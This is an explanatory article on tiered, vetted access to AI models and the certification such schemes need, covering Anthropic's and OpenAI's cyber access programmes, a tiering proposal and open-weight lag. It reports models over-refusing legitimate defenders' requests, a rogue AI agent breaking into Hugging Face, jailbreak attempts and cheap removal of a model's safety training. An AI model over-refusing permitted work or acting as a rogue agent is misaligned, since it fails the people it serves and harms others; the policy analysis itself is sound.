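# Tiered access to AI by use and risk, and the certification it would need

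## What access tiers and certificates are

A tiered access scheme gives people different artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities, or the same capability on different terms, according to what they will use it for and how much harm it could do. Each level in the scheme is an access tier, with its own conditions on who may use the capability and for what. AI companies run such schemes for their most powerful models, legislators have written others into law, and researchers have proposed more. The schemes depend on somebody checking claims, such as an applicant's claim to be a security firm or a tutoring service's promise to delete its pupils' conversations. One way to check is certification, a written statement by an independent body that a product, organisation or person meets a stated standard.

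### One model on three sets of terms

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of approved organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they cost the same and differ only in their safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse, redirect or report certain requests. On Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen users' requests. When they detect one that involves hacking, biology or chemistry, or that looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, a weaker Anthropic model answers instead.

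A student can use Fable 5 without applying for anything. At launch, its classifiers sent most biology questions, including homework, to a weaker model, but Anthropic retrained them in August and cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to the weaker model.

A hospital that wants to enter patient records must also meet the requirements of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. It has to sign a contract called a business associate agreement and use a version of the service that Anthropic has set up for such records. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, it must also let the company keep its traffic for 30 days. If the hospital has switched on "zero data retention", its requests to Fable 5 return an error.

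Any user may ask Anthropic's public models to review code or sort through security alerts, but the classifiers may interrupt someone who analyses malware or checks whether a software flaw is exploitable. To lift those blocks, the security firm applies to the scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It submits details of the organisation and the person applying, describes its security work, and states that it has the required security controls. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw the access it grants. Checking an applicant's identity, organisation and purpose in this way is called vetting, and a developer's scheme that relaxes safeguards for vetted users is called a trusted access programme.

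### Sorting tools, users and uses

An access scheme can sort tools by how capable they are, users by who they are, or uses by what they are for. Most schemes combine these methods, and each method fails in a different way.

Sorting the tool means giving the public a weaker system and a few people a stronger one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, when it published the smaller versions first. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, called model size a very imprecise control because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at writing fake news. Sorting by capability alone therefore removes useful abilities along with dangerous ones.

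A developer can decide access by the user's identity and trustworthiness or by the purpose the model will serve. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who does not want a language model to make medical diagnoses. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which changes the model for everyone, or reject applicants who intend to use it for diagnosis. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 sorted uses. The company generally allowed programs that picked keywords out of a passage, banned spam, and decided case by case on uses involving social media posts.

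Sorting access by use is difficult because much of what a powerful model can do is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers began by isolating the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner would ask for help with that work in much the same way. A scheme that sorts by use therefore tends to fall back on checking who is asking. Identity is imperfect evidence too, since someone who works for an honest employer may still misuse the model.

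In *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), the NTIA, a United States government agency for telecommunications and information policy, distinguished tiers based on an application's risk from tiers based on a model's capability, and saw merit in both. The European Union's AI Act leans towards the first, since its risk categories depend largely on what a system is for. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that debates about releasing AI confuse deciding how capable a system may become with deciding who may have it. A limit on capability alone cannot account for a capability that is dangerous in some people's hands but harmless in most.

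### Misuse by users and exploitation by services

Access schemes also have two separate aims: protecting the world from users who would misuse AI, and protecting users from services that would take advantage of them. Checks against misuse apply to the customer, as when Anthropic vets the security firm, while checks against exploitation apply to the provider of the service, whether it is public, nonprofit or for-profit. A service that meets one aim may not meet the other. For example, a chatbot could refuse every question about nerve agents and still be designed to keep a lonely teenager paying for a subscription.

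An exploitative service profits from its users' ignorance, dependence or lack of alternatives, against their interests. For example, a company is exploitative if it knows pupils learn nothing from its AI tutor but keeps selling it to schools that cannot tell. A company that charges a high price for a tutor that works is not exploitative, and neither is an honest company whose tutor turns out to be mediocre.

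Ignorance is the most common vulnerability, because users can seldom judge an AI system by using it. The Forum on Information and Democracy, in *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024), applied the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market to AI. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then decline to sell at that price, the average quality falls, and buyers offer even less. A trustworthy label would stop this decline by letting good sellers prove the quality of what they sell. The analogy is fair but limited, because an AI service, unlike a used car, may try to keep its users coming back. A label helps less against dependence, since a user may know exactly what the service is doing and stay anyway. Design can help with dependence. For example, Anthropic's *Navigating AI in higher education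 together* describes a learning mode in which Claude asks students questions instead of giving them the answer.

The two aims can also conflict, as the hospital's terms show. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic so that its staff can spot attacks spread over many requests. This protects the world from misuse, but the burden falls on patients, whose records stay on a company's servers for a month. Anthropic has promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it. A hospital cannot easily confirm either promise from outside, and certification exists to provide that kind of confirmation.

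### Why tiers need hosted access

An access tier is useful only if someone can enforce it after the model is released. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run, copy or change the model without telling anyone. Under hosted access, the file stays on servers the provider controls, and users send requests over the internet.

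The idea of building tiers on this arrangement comes from two works. Shevlane (2022) coined the term "structured access" for controlled, arm's-length interaction in which people can use a model without getting the information they would need to rebuild it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels: fully closed, released in stages, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open.

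Shevlane divides the controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting round the use controls by altering the model or building their own copy. The use controls don't work without the second group, which is why hosting matters. A developer that runs the model itself can watch for abuse, limit how many requests each customer makes, fix safeguards, cut off a user or shut the model down. Anthropic suspended everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, on an order from the US government. If the weights had been public, people could have kept running their own copies.

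With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, none of those powers applies to downloaded copies. A determined owner can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about modified versions. Restricting downloads to approved people helps somewhat, but Solaiman notes that researchers share files within their circles. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers first offered hosted access.

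Hosting is necessary for tiers, then, but it does not make them secure. Customers can share their passwords or let others watch their screens. They can also look for "jailbreaks", wordings that get past the safeguards. Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at launch, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial.

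There is also a serious case against keeping weights private at all. Open weights let a hospital run a model on its own machines, so that no patient data leaves the building. They also let researchers reproduce and audit results, and let speakers of neglected languages adapt a model when its developer never would. With hosted access, all these people depend on the host's permission, and critics object that this centralises power. Shevlane replies that downloads let each person use the technology as they like but give them no say in the rules that everyone else follows. Collective control, Shevlane argues, needs some point at which to apply it, and governments or civil society bodies could set the terms there. This is a good answer where outsiders do get such a say, but the objection stands where the developer alone writes the terms. Toh and Jain, who favour tiers, concede that restricting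 the most capable systems concentrates capability in fewer hands, and they would keep open weights for less capable ones.

### From self-declaration to accreditation

Other industries describe the kind of checking that tiers require with terms from ISO and IEC, two international organisations that publish technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. In law, the term usually means the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets legal or technical requirements. The value of the demonstration depends heavily on who carries it out.

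Suppose that a company sells an AI tutor to schools, and that a published standard requires it to delete pupils' conversations after 30 days. The company can test its own system and announce that it complies, which ISO/IEC calls a declaration, or first-party attestation. The result is still first-party if the company hires a consultant it controls to do the test. A school district considering buying the tutor can send its own engineer to check it. This is a second-party check, because the district has an interest as a user. ISO/IEC also puts consumer groups and product regulators in this category, because they represent users' interests. Only a third-party statement counts as certification, such as a certificate from a laboratory that has examined the tutor, is independent of the company and has no stake in using the tutor.

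The opening example contains three assurances, none of which is certification. The security firm's statement that it has the required controls is a declaration about itself. Anthropic's review of the application resembles a second-party check, since Anthropic has its own reasons to care about the answer. "HIPAA-ready" is Anthropic's description of its own service.

Anyone who relies on a certificate has to trust the laboratory that issued it instead of the company. Accreditation is official confirmation that a certifying body is competent and impartial. The accreditation body does not test the tutor itself, but examines whether the laboratory has the technical skill to test tutors, is free of conflicts of interest, and would reach the same result next time. Accreditation is the last level of checking, and its authority may come from government, contracts or simply market acceptance. ISO writes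 standards but does not certify or accredit anyone, so a company that advertises an "ISO certificate" got it from another body. Independent verification organisations are a newer type of body, similar to accredited certifiers, that a government designates to assess the safety of AI systems.

A certificate covers only what is within its scope, so an AI tutor certified for deleting data may still be bad at fractions. After issuing a certificate, the certifier can repeat its checks, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer complies. A valid certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee.

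### Certificates for organisations, products and people

The standard AI companies are most likely to cite is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems, meaning the policies, roles and records an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certificate shows that the tutoring company has, for instance, named someone responsible for risks and written down how it makes decisions. It does not show that the tutor is safe, because a well-run company can still sell a harmful product. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the EU AI Act's focus on individual systems. BSI, a British company that sells certification, tells customers that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

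A product certificate comes closer to what a school wants to know. The relevant standard, ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO/IEC, 2012), sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services, not for the tutor itself. Accreditation bodies can use it to assess those certifiers. Somebody else has to write the criteria for the product, so a competent certifier can still apply weak criteria. The Forum on Information and Democracy proposes that a nonprofit body led by civil society write the criteria for public interest AI. Providers would first assess themselves, mainly to learn what the criteria require, and then be assessed by a certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 17065.

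AI products also change faster than certificates do. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of launch, so a certificate issued for it in June would have been out of date by August. A product certificate cannot cover what customers do with the product either. A tool that finds flaws in software can work exactly as its maker promises, and criminals can still use it to break into computers.

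A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17024, governs the bodies that certify people. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, uses a person's skills to illustrate the levels of checking: someone can call themselves competent, their trainer can vouch for them, or they can pass an impartial examination. A certificate based on such an examination could help an access scheme that sorts users, because each developer would not have to test every applicant's knowledge. But an examination measures what a person can do, and a developer worried about misuse needs to know what the person intends, since the applicant with the best marks might well be the most dangerous one to give a hacking tool.

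## Two proposals for setting the tiers

Toh and Jain propose assigning every kind of AI system to a tier according to the harm it could do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) covers only cybersecurity, and gives as much weight to who the user is as to what the model can do.

### Learning, exploration and frontier work

Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model has three tiers. Under their scheme, access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more dangerous if misused, and widen with evidence that the system is safe. "The frontier" here means the most capable models at a given time.

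| Tier | Capability | Who may use it | Weights | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Deliberately limited | Anyone, even anonymously | Open | None required |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Substantial, but below the frontier | Registered users, on stricter terms for stronger systems | Open or restricted | User's identity and usage |
| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | At or near the frontier | Vetted organisations with approved purposes | Not downloadable | Full logs of identity and use |

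Students, teachers and curious members of the public would use the learning tier, while researchers and most businesses would use the exploration tier. The frontier tier would be for work in fields such as defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure.

Toh and Jain would set a system's tier by four characteristics, which they call axes. The first is capability (C). To separate the frontier tier from the one below, they would rely mainly on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A regulator could also estimate capability from the amount of computing used in training, which is known before the model exists, but this is less reliable because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing.

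Autonomy (A) has five levels. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools, such as web search, and a person confirms each use. At level 2, it carries out multi-step plans and stops at checkpoints for human approval. At level 3, it works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world. At level 4, it can acquire resources, create further agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the frontier tier even if its capability is modest.

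Domain consequence (D) reflects how bad a failure or misuse could be in the field where people use the system. The last axis, usage and safety (S), combines the developer's declared purpose with evidence about the system's behaviour, including test results, past incidents and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to remove them.

Each axis suggests a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest:

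T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

T is the system's final tier, and T_C, T_A, T_D and T_S are the tiers suggested by capability, autonomy, domain consequence, and usage and safety. One high score puts a system in the frontier tier, even if its other scores are low.

A second formula limits how widely the developer may offer the system:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X is the breadth of access, from 0, where nobody has the system, to 1, where anyone can download it anonymously. B is the broadest access allowed for a system with those four characteristics. B never rises as capability, autonomy or domain consequence increases, and never falls as demonstrated safety increases. It reaches zero at a capability ceiling, C_max, above which Toh and Jain think nobody should build a system.

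They also derive B from risk. A regulator sets a limit on expected harm, and B is the largest X that keeps expected harm within that limit. Broader access raises expected harm because it weakens identity checks, logs and the power to cut users off. The formula has no term for the benefits of access, so it treats a medical research tool and a novelty chatbot alike if they are equally risky.

### A school tutor built on a frontier model

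Suppose a company builds a mathematics tutor on a frontier model and sells it to schools. The tutor only answers pupils' questions, so its autonomy suggests tier 1, as do its domain and declared purpose. But it runs on a frontier model, so T_C is 3. The rule gives max(3, 1, 1, 1) = 3, so the tutor belongs in the frontier tier.

Toh and Jain state that a declared purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands. This makes sense as protection against misuse. A pupil who gets round the tutor's instructions has access to a frontier model, however the product is labelled. If labels could lower a tier, someone could also get a hacking tool into a lower tier by selling it as a cybersecurity course.

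The frontier tier would be a heavy burden for a school, though. Pupils could no longer use the tutor anonymously, and somebody would have to log what they did with it. The company could avoid this by switching to a smaller model, which Toh and Jain say would deliver most of the teaching value. They offer no measurements to support this, and a school might reasonably prefer a tutor that makes fewer mistakes. Even with a smaller model, if the company later let the tutor run for weeks by itself, emailing parents and booking lessons, its autonomy would reach level 3 and push it back towards the frontier tier.

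### Missing thresholds and shared models

The tutor was an easy case because its model was plainly at the frontier. The rule can't be applied to a model somewhat behind the frontier until somebody supplies thresholds. Toh and Jain set no test score that separates one tier from the next, and they describe the curves in their diagrams as illustrative, not measured. They also define the top tier both by closeness to the frontier and by dangerous abilities. A model at the frontier in June may be well behind it by December but still just as able to help a criminal. If the threshold moves with the frontier, restrictions on that model will lapse while it is still dangerous, but if the threshold stays fixed, more and more ordinary products will cross it as the technology improves.

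On the usage and safety axis, S stands for both the evidence of safety and the ambition of the purpose. Better evidence should widen access, but a more ambitious purpose, such as running a power grid, should narrow it. A certifier would need a way to combine the two, and the proposal doesn't provide one.

The rule also causes problems when a company sells one model with two sets of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a regulator scores the underlying model, both products go into the frontier tier and the public loses access to Fable 5. Strong safeguards would not prevent this, because under the tier rule they can only give a product the broadest access its tier permits. The second formula lets B rise with safety, so it could allow Fable 5 a much wider audience than Mythos 5. The two formulas can therefore give different results for the same product. A regulator could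 instead score each product with its safeguards switched on, but it would then have to test how well those safeguards resist attack, and retest them whenever the developer changed them.

Toh and Jain consider three candidates for assigning the tiers. Developers could do it themselves under published frameworks, which is fast but leaves nobody to check them. Legislators could write thresholds into law, which carries authority but is slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies each assignment after auditing the developer's declared purpose and safety evidence. They have in mind national AI safety institutes, along with an international body that would publish the criteria as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet protocols.

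The comparison with internet protocols makes the plan look more workable than it is. Companies adopt those protocols because their products would not connect to anyone else's without them. A developer has no such reason to accept a tier that shrinks its market, so a certifying body would probably need legal authority to enforce the tiers.

### Sorting defenders by importance and readiness

*Asymmetry by Design* advises developers on how to give defenders of computer systems an advantage over attackers, a strategy it calls differential access. The developer first measures its model's hacking skill, for instance on a British government scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). It then considers which defenders could use the model and chooses among three approaches.

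Promote Access is for lower-risk models, including those that open-weight models already match. The developer releases the model openly or encourages defenders to adopt it, for example by giving early access to start-ups that protect power grids.

For medium-risk models, the developer would use Manage Access, which relies on identity checks, monitoring and tiers. In one sample scheme, large security companies and makers of operating systems get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can ask it for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is real), but not for a plan to attack a particular target. Everyone else gets the model with ordinary safeguards.

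Deny by Default is reserved for extreme cases, such as a model that could give a small criminal gang the abilities of a state, or one that could exploit flaws too quickly for defenders to report them privately and wait for a fix. Only a few defenders would get access to such a model. Others might instead hire its owner to stage a realistic attack on their systems and report the findings.

The developer chooses defenders by their criticality, which is how much the rest of society depends on them, and their maturity, which is how secure they already are and how readily they could use an AI tool. Apple and Microsoft score high on both, so they get access early. Many energy companies are critical but not mature, because they run decades-old control equipment and employ few AI specialists, so the developer may do more good by giving access to the security firms that protect them. Independent researchers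 are mature but less critical, and would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

Certification has a modest role here. A developer can judge an applicant's maturity from past incidents, outside audits and certificates such as ISO 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security. These help show whether the applicant is likely to let the model be stolen, which matters because the most trusted users are also the most attractive targets for thieves.

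Like Toh and Jain, *Asymmetry by Design* rates a model by its highest score, so a model rated 2 in one area of hacking and 5 in another counts as a 5. But it lets safeguards reduce a model's effective capability, so it can handle one model sold on two sets of terms. Its weakness is that sorting by importance and readiness unfairly favours large, rich organisations, and the paper warns that schools, water utilities and clinics could fall further behind. It also leaves the choice of who gets access largely to the developer, who may be choosing among its own customers and competitors.

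### If open-weight models follow within months

The main objection to both proposals is that tiers only delay unrestricted access to a model's capabilities. Open-weight models lag behind the most capable models, but once people can download one that matches a restricted model, the restriction protects very little.

By the latest estimate, restricting access to closed models delays public access to similar abilities by about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best open-weight model on 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a general index of ability. That closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

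For hacking the delay seems to be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in mid-2026 and found them 4 to 7 months behind, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported that lag for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A general score can also flatter a model. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Raschka's leader, was 95 days behind on the general index at release, yet UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.)

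The true gap may be wider than most of these figures suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated an average general lag of four months in May 2026, but counted an open-weight model as level if it came within statistical error of a closed one. When the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI also suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for published tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which none of these comparisons can include.

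People who have the model's file also need the hardware to run it. According to a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more AI chips. Few criminals own that much hardware. Others can rent the model from a hosting company, but that company could choose to vet its customers too.

None of this removes the objection. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted an earlier hacking-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders. By September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could also build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in portraying open ones as dangerous, but Z.ai had given a similar warning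 about its own product. Z.ai even used a tier itself, though a very short one. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it delayed the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model under controlled conditions. It then released them under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

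According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that releasing the weights was fairer to defenders because advanced tools should reach smaller security teams and people who write open-source software, not only the partners of a few closed companies. Cost strengthens the argument. AISI compared Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 with a comparable Anthropic model on a hacking task that both always solved, and calculated that the task cost about $6 with GLM-5.2 and about $15 with the Anthropic model at the developers' advertised prices. Defenders who download the weights also cannot lose access overnight, the way Fable 5's users did in June.

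The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack and most hospitals do not.

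Toh and Jain concede much of the objection. They write that weights leak and some developers will publish regardless, so tiers make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive without ending it. They add that regulators would have to coordinate across borders. That is hard when the leading open-weight models come from China and many of the companies with the most to restrict are American.

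*Asymmetry by Design* has a better answer, because its aim is to delay attackers. It assumes that they will eventually get similar abilities, from open-weight models or by theft, and proposes that defenders use the time before then. Developers could agree, for example, to give major software makers 90 days with a new model to search their own products for flaws. If this came before general release, it would add to whatever lead closed models already had over open-weight ones. Once open-weight models caught up, the developer could move to Promote Access, since refusing defenders would no longer protect anyone.

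The value of a few months depends on how quickly defenders can act. A large software company can find and repair many flaws in that time, but its customers still have to install the repairs, and publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A browser can update itself within days, but a power company may need years to replace vulnerable control equipment, which is longer than any current estimate of the lag.

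## OpenAI's levels of access for security work

OpenAI already runs a scheme much like the Manage Access approach in *Asymmetry by Design*. It began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, and the company now calls it Daybreak. Every customer starts at Standard, with ordinary safeguards. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red is for security professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission, to find weak points before criminals do.

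### What approval changes

OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful hacking requests and, like Anthropic, screens requests with classifiers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the classifiers at first sent suspicious requests to a model with weaker hacking skills.

Blue and Red loosen different parts of this system. When OpenAI introduced them in August, Blue removed the outside screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but left the model's own training alone. Red gave access to a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do some specialised tasks better. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version went along with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting round a login:

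| Model and level | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (an earlier specialised model), Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference on this test, because the model itself still refused. The test consists of the kind of work Red is meant for, so Blue could still be useful for code review or malware analysis, but OpenAI gave no comparable figure for either.

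OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an earlier comparison, based on single requests. One request was for code that exploits a publicly known flaw. A defender might need such code to check that a repair works. The default GPT-5.5 either refused or offered defensive help instead, such as a tool for spotting vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the code and the instructions. Another request was to try the attack on a live system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help users check their own systems, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and ran it successfully on a test machine.

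OpenAI chose these examples, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the models keep to their levels. But they do show a problem with sorting users, because neither request contained proof that the user had permission to attack the target. The extra help depended on the account's access level, so only the user's honesty ensured that a particular attack was authorised.

A higher tier has not always meant a more capable model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, so it did not expect the model to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and reporting flaws, partly because the specialised model sometimes wrote less detailed reports. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, outperforms the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according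 to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Red customers now get a model that is more capable as well as less likely to refuse, so a wrongly approved customer could do more damage.

### How the tiers moved during 2026

The programme opened on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging dangerous capabilities. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that OpenAI checks who is asking because some requests, such as one to find flaws in a program, are dual-use. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and an invitation-only scheme offered more permissive models.

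OpenAI added further tiers on 14 April, with GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI made it more permissive and more capable on 22 June.

In July, a rogue agent built with OpenAI technology broke into Hugging Face. Leading American models could not tell a defender from an attacker and declined to help analyse the attack, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. The incident was awkward for OpenAI because it showed how strict safeguards can hinder defenders. Channel NewsAsia's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to trusted access afterwards, but a victim needs that access during an attack, when there may be no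 time to apply.

OpenAI released Blue and Red on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates.

OpenAI's models then became too capable for the new tiers. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the level above High. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later, but limited its advanced security abilities to a small group of testers and promised to offer them through Blue later. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government, and OpenAI declined to name the organisations in the group. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*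 (Shao, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, went to a few Red customers on 5 November and that the rest of Red would get it within weeks.

By late November, OpenAI's help page defined the "reduced" level as having fewer refusals and the "standard" level as having the same safeguards the public gets.

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
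| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard | Standard, but reduced for Blue users in an organisation approved for Red | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

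Users therefore need a higher tier to get the same reduction in refusals from a stronger model. A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but gets the same GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who never applied. In August, Blue approval reduced refusals from one of OpenAI's strongest public models. Three months later, the same approval did so only for older models.

OpenAI has moved the boundary in the other direction too. An earlier version of its help page listed Astra only under standard safeguards, and the exception for Blue users in Red organisations came later. Neither version gives a test score or other threshold for placing a model, so customers have to take it on trust that GPT-6.2 Sol needs Red and GPT-6 Sol does not. Toh and Jain's proposal also lacks thresholds, but it has not been put into practice, while OpenAI's decisions already determine what defenders can do.

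Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. The complaint has some merit even though open-weight models are months behind at hacking, because a weaker model that carries out a request is more useful than a stronger one that refuses it. Researchers at large security firms can ask their employers to apply for Red, but independent researchers don't have that option.

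### From application to request

If a bank wants Red access for its security team, any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the bank's security skills, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last factor leaves the company wide discretion over who gets an advantage, although in April it promised "clear, objective criteria" and more automated decisions.

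Signing a contract or paying does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a $1 billion commitment, made in September, to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. The subsidy lowers the cost for applicants with little money, but they still need approval.

If OpenAI approves the bank, the usual safeguards stay in place at first. The bank's administrator must enable the relaxed ones for chosen employees, or for chosen projects if the bank's own software sends requests to the model. An analyst must then turn them on for the request itself. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the analyst does this with a switch that is off by default. These steps keep the relaxed model out of other services on the same account, such as the bank's customer chatbot. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and a verified security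 set-up, and the bank's software can reach it only from internet addresses on an approved list.

Account security matters because anyone who steals a login also gets the approval attached to it. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection, and from 1 September it required hardware security keys for every individual account in Daybreak. Under the May rules, organisations could instead attest that their staff use phishing-resistant logins. In ISO/IEC's terms, this attestation is a first-party declaration, and it covers the customers with the most powerful models.

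The bank may not resell its access, build it into a product or let customers use it. It may test a system it does not own if the owner has explicitly agreed. Companies that want to serve customers must use a separate partner programme. Axios named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among those that can put the models into their security products and services. A small clinic might benefit through a supplier without applying for access itself.

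Some safeguards remain even under Red, and OpenAI monitors use. It can also lower a user's access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged by the company as potentially high risk. This is in effect a tier below Standard, which the help page's table omits.

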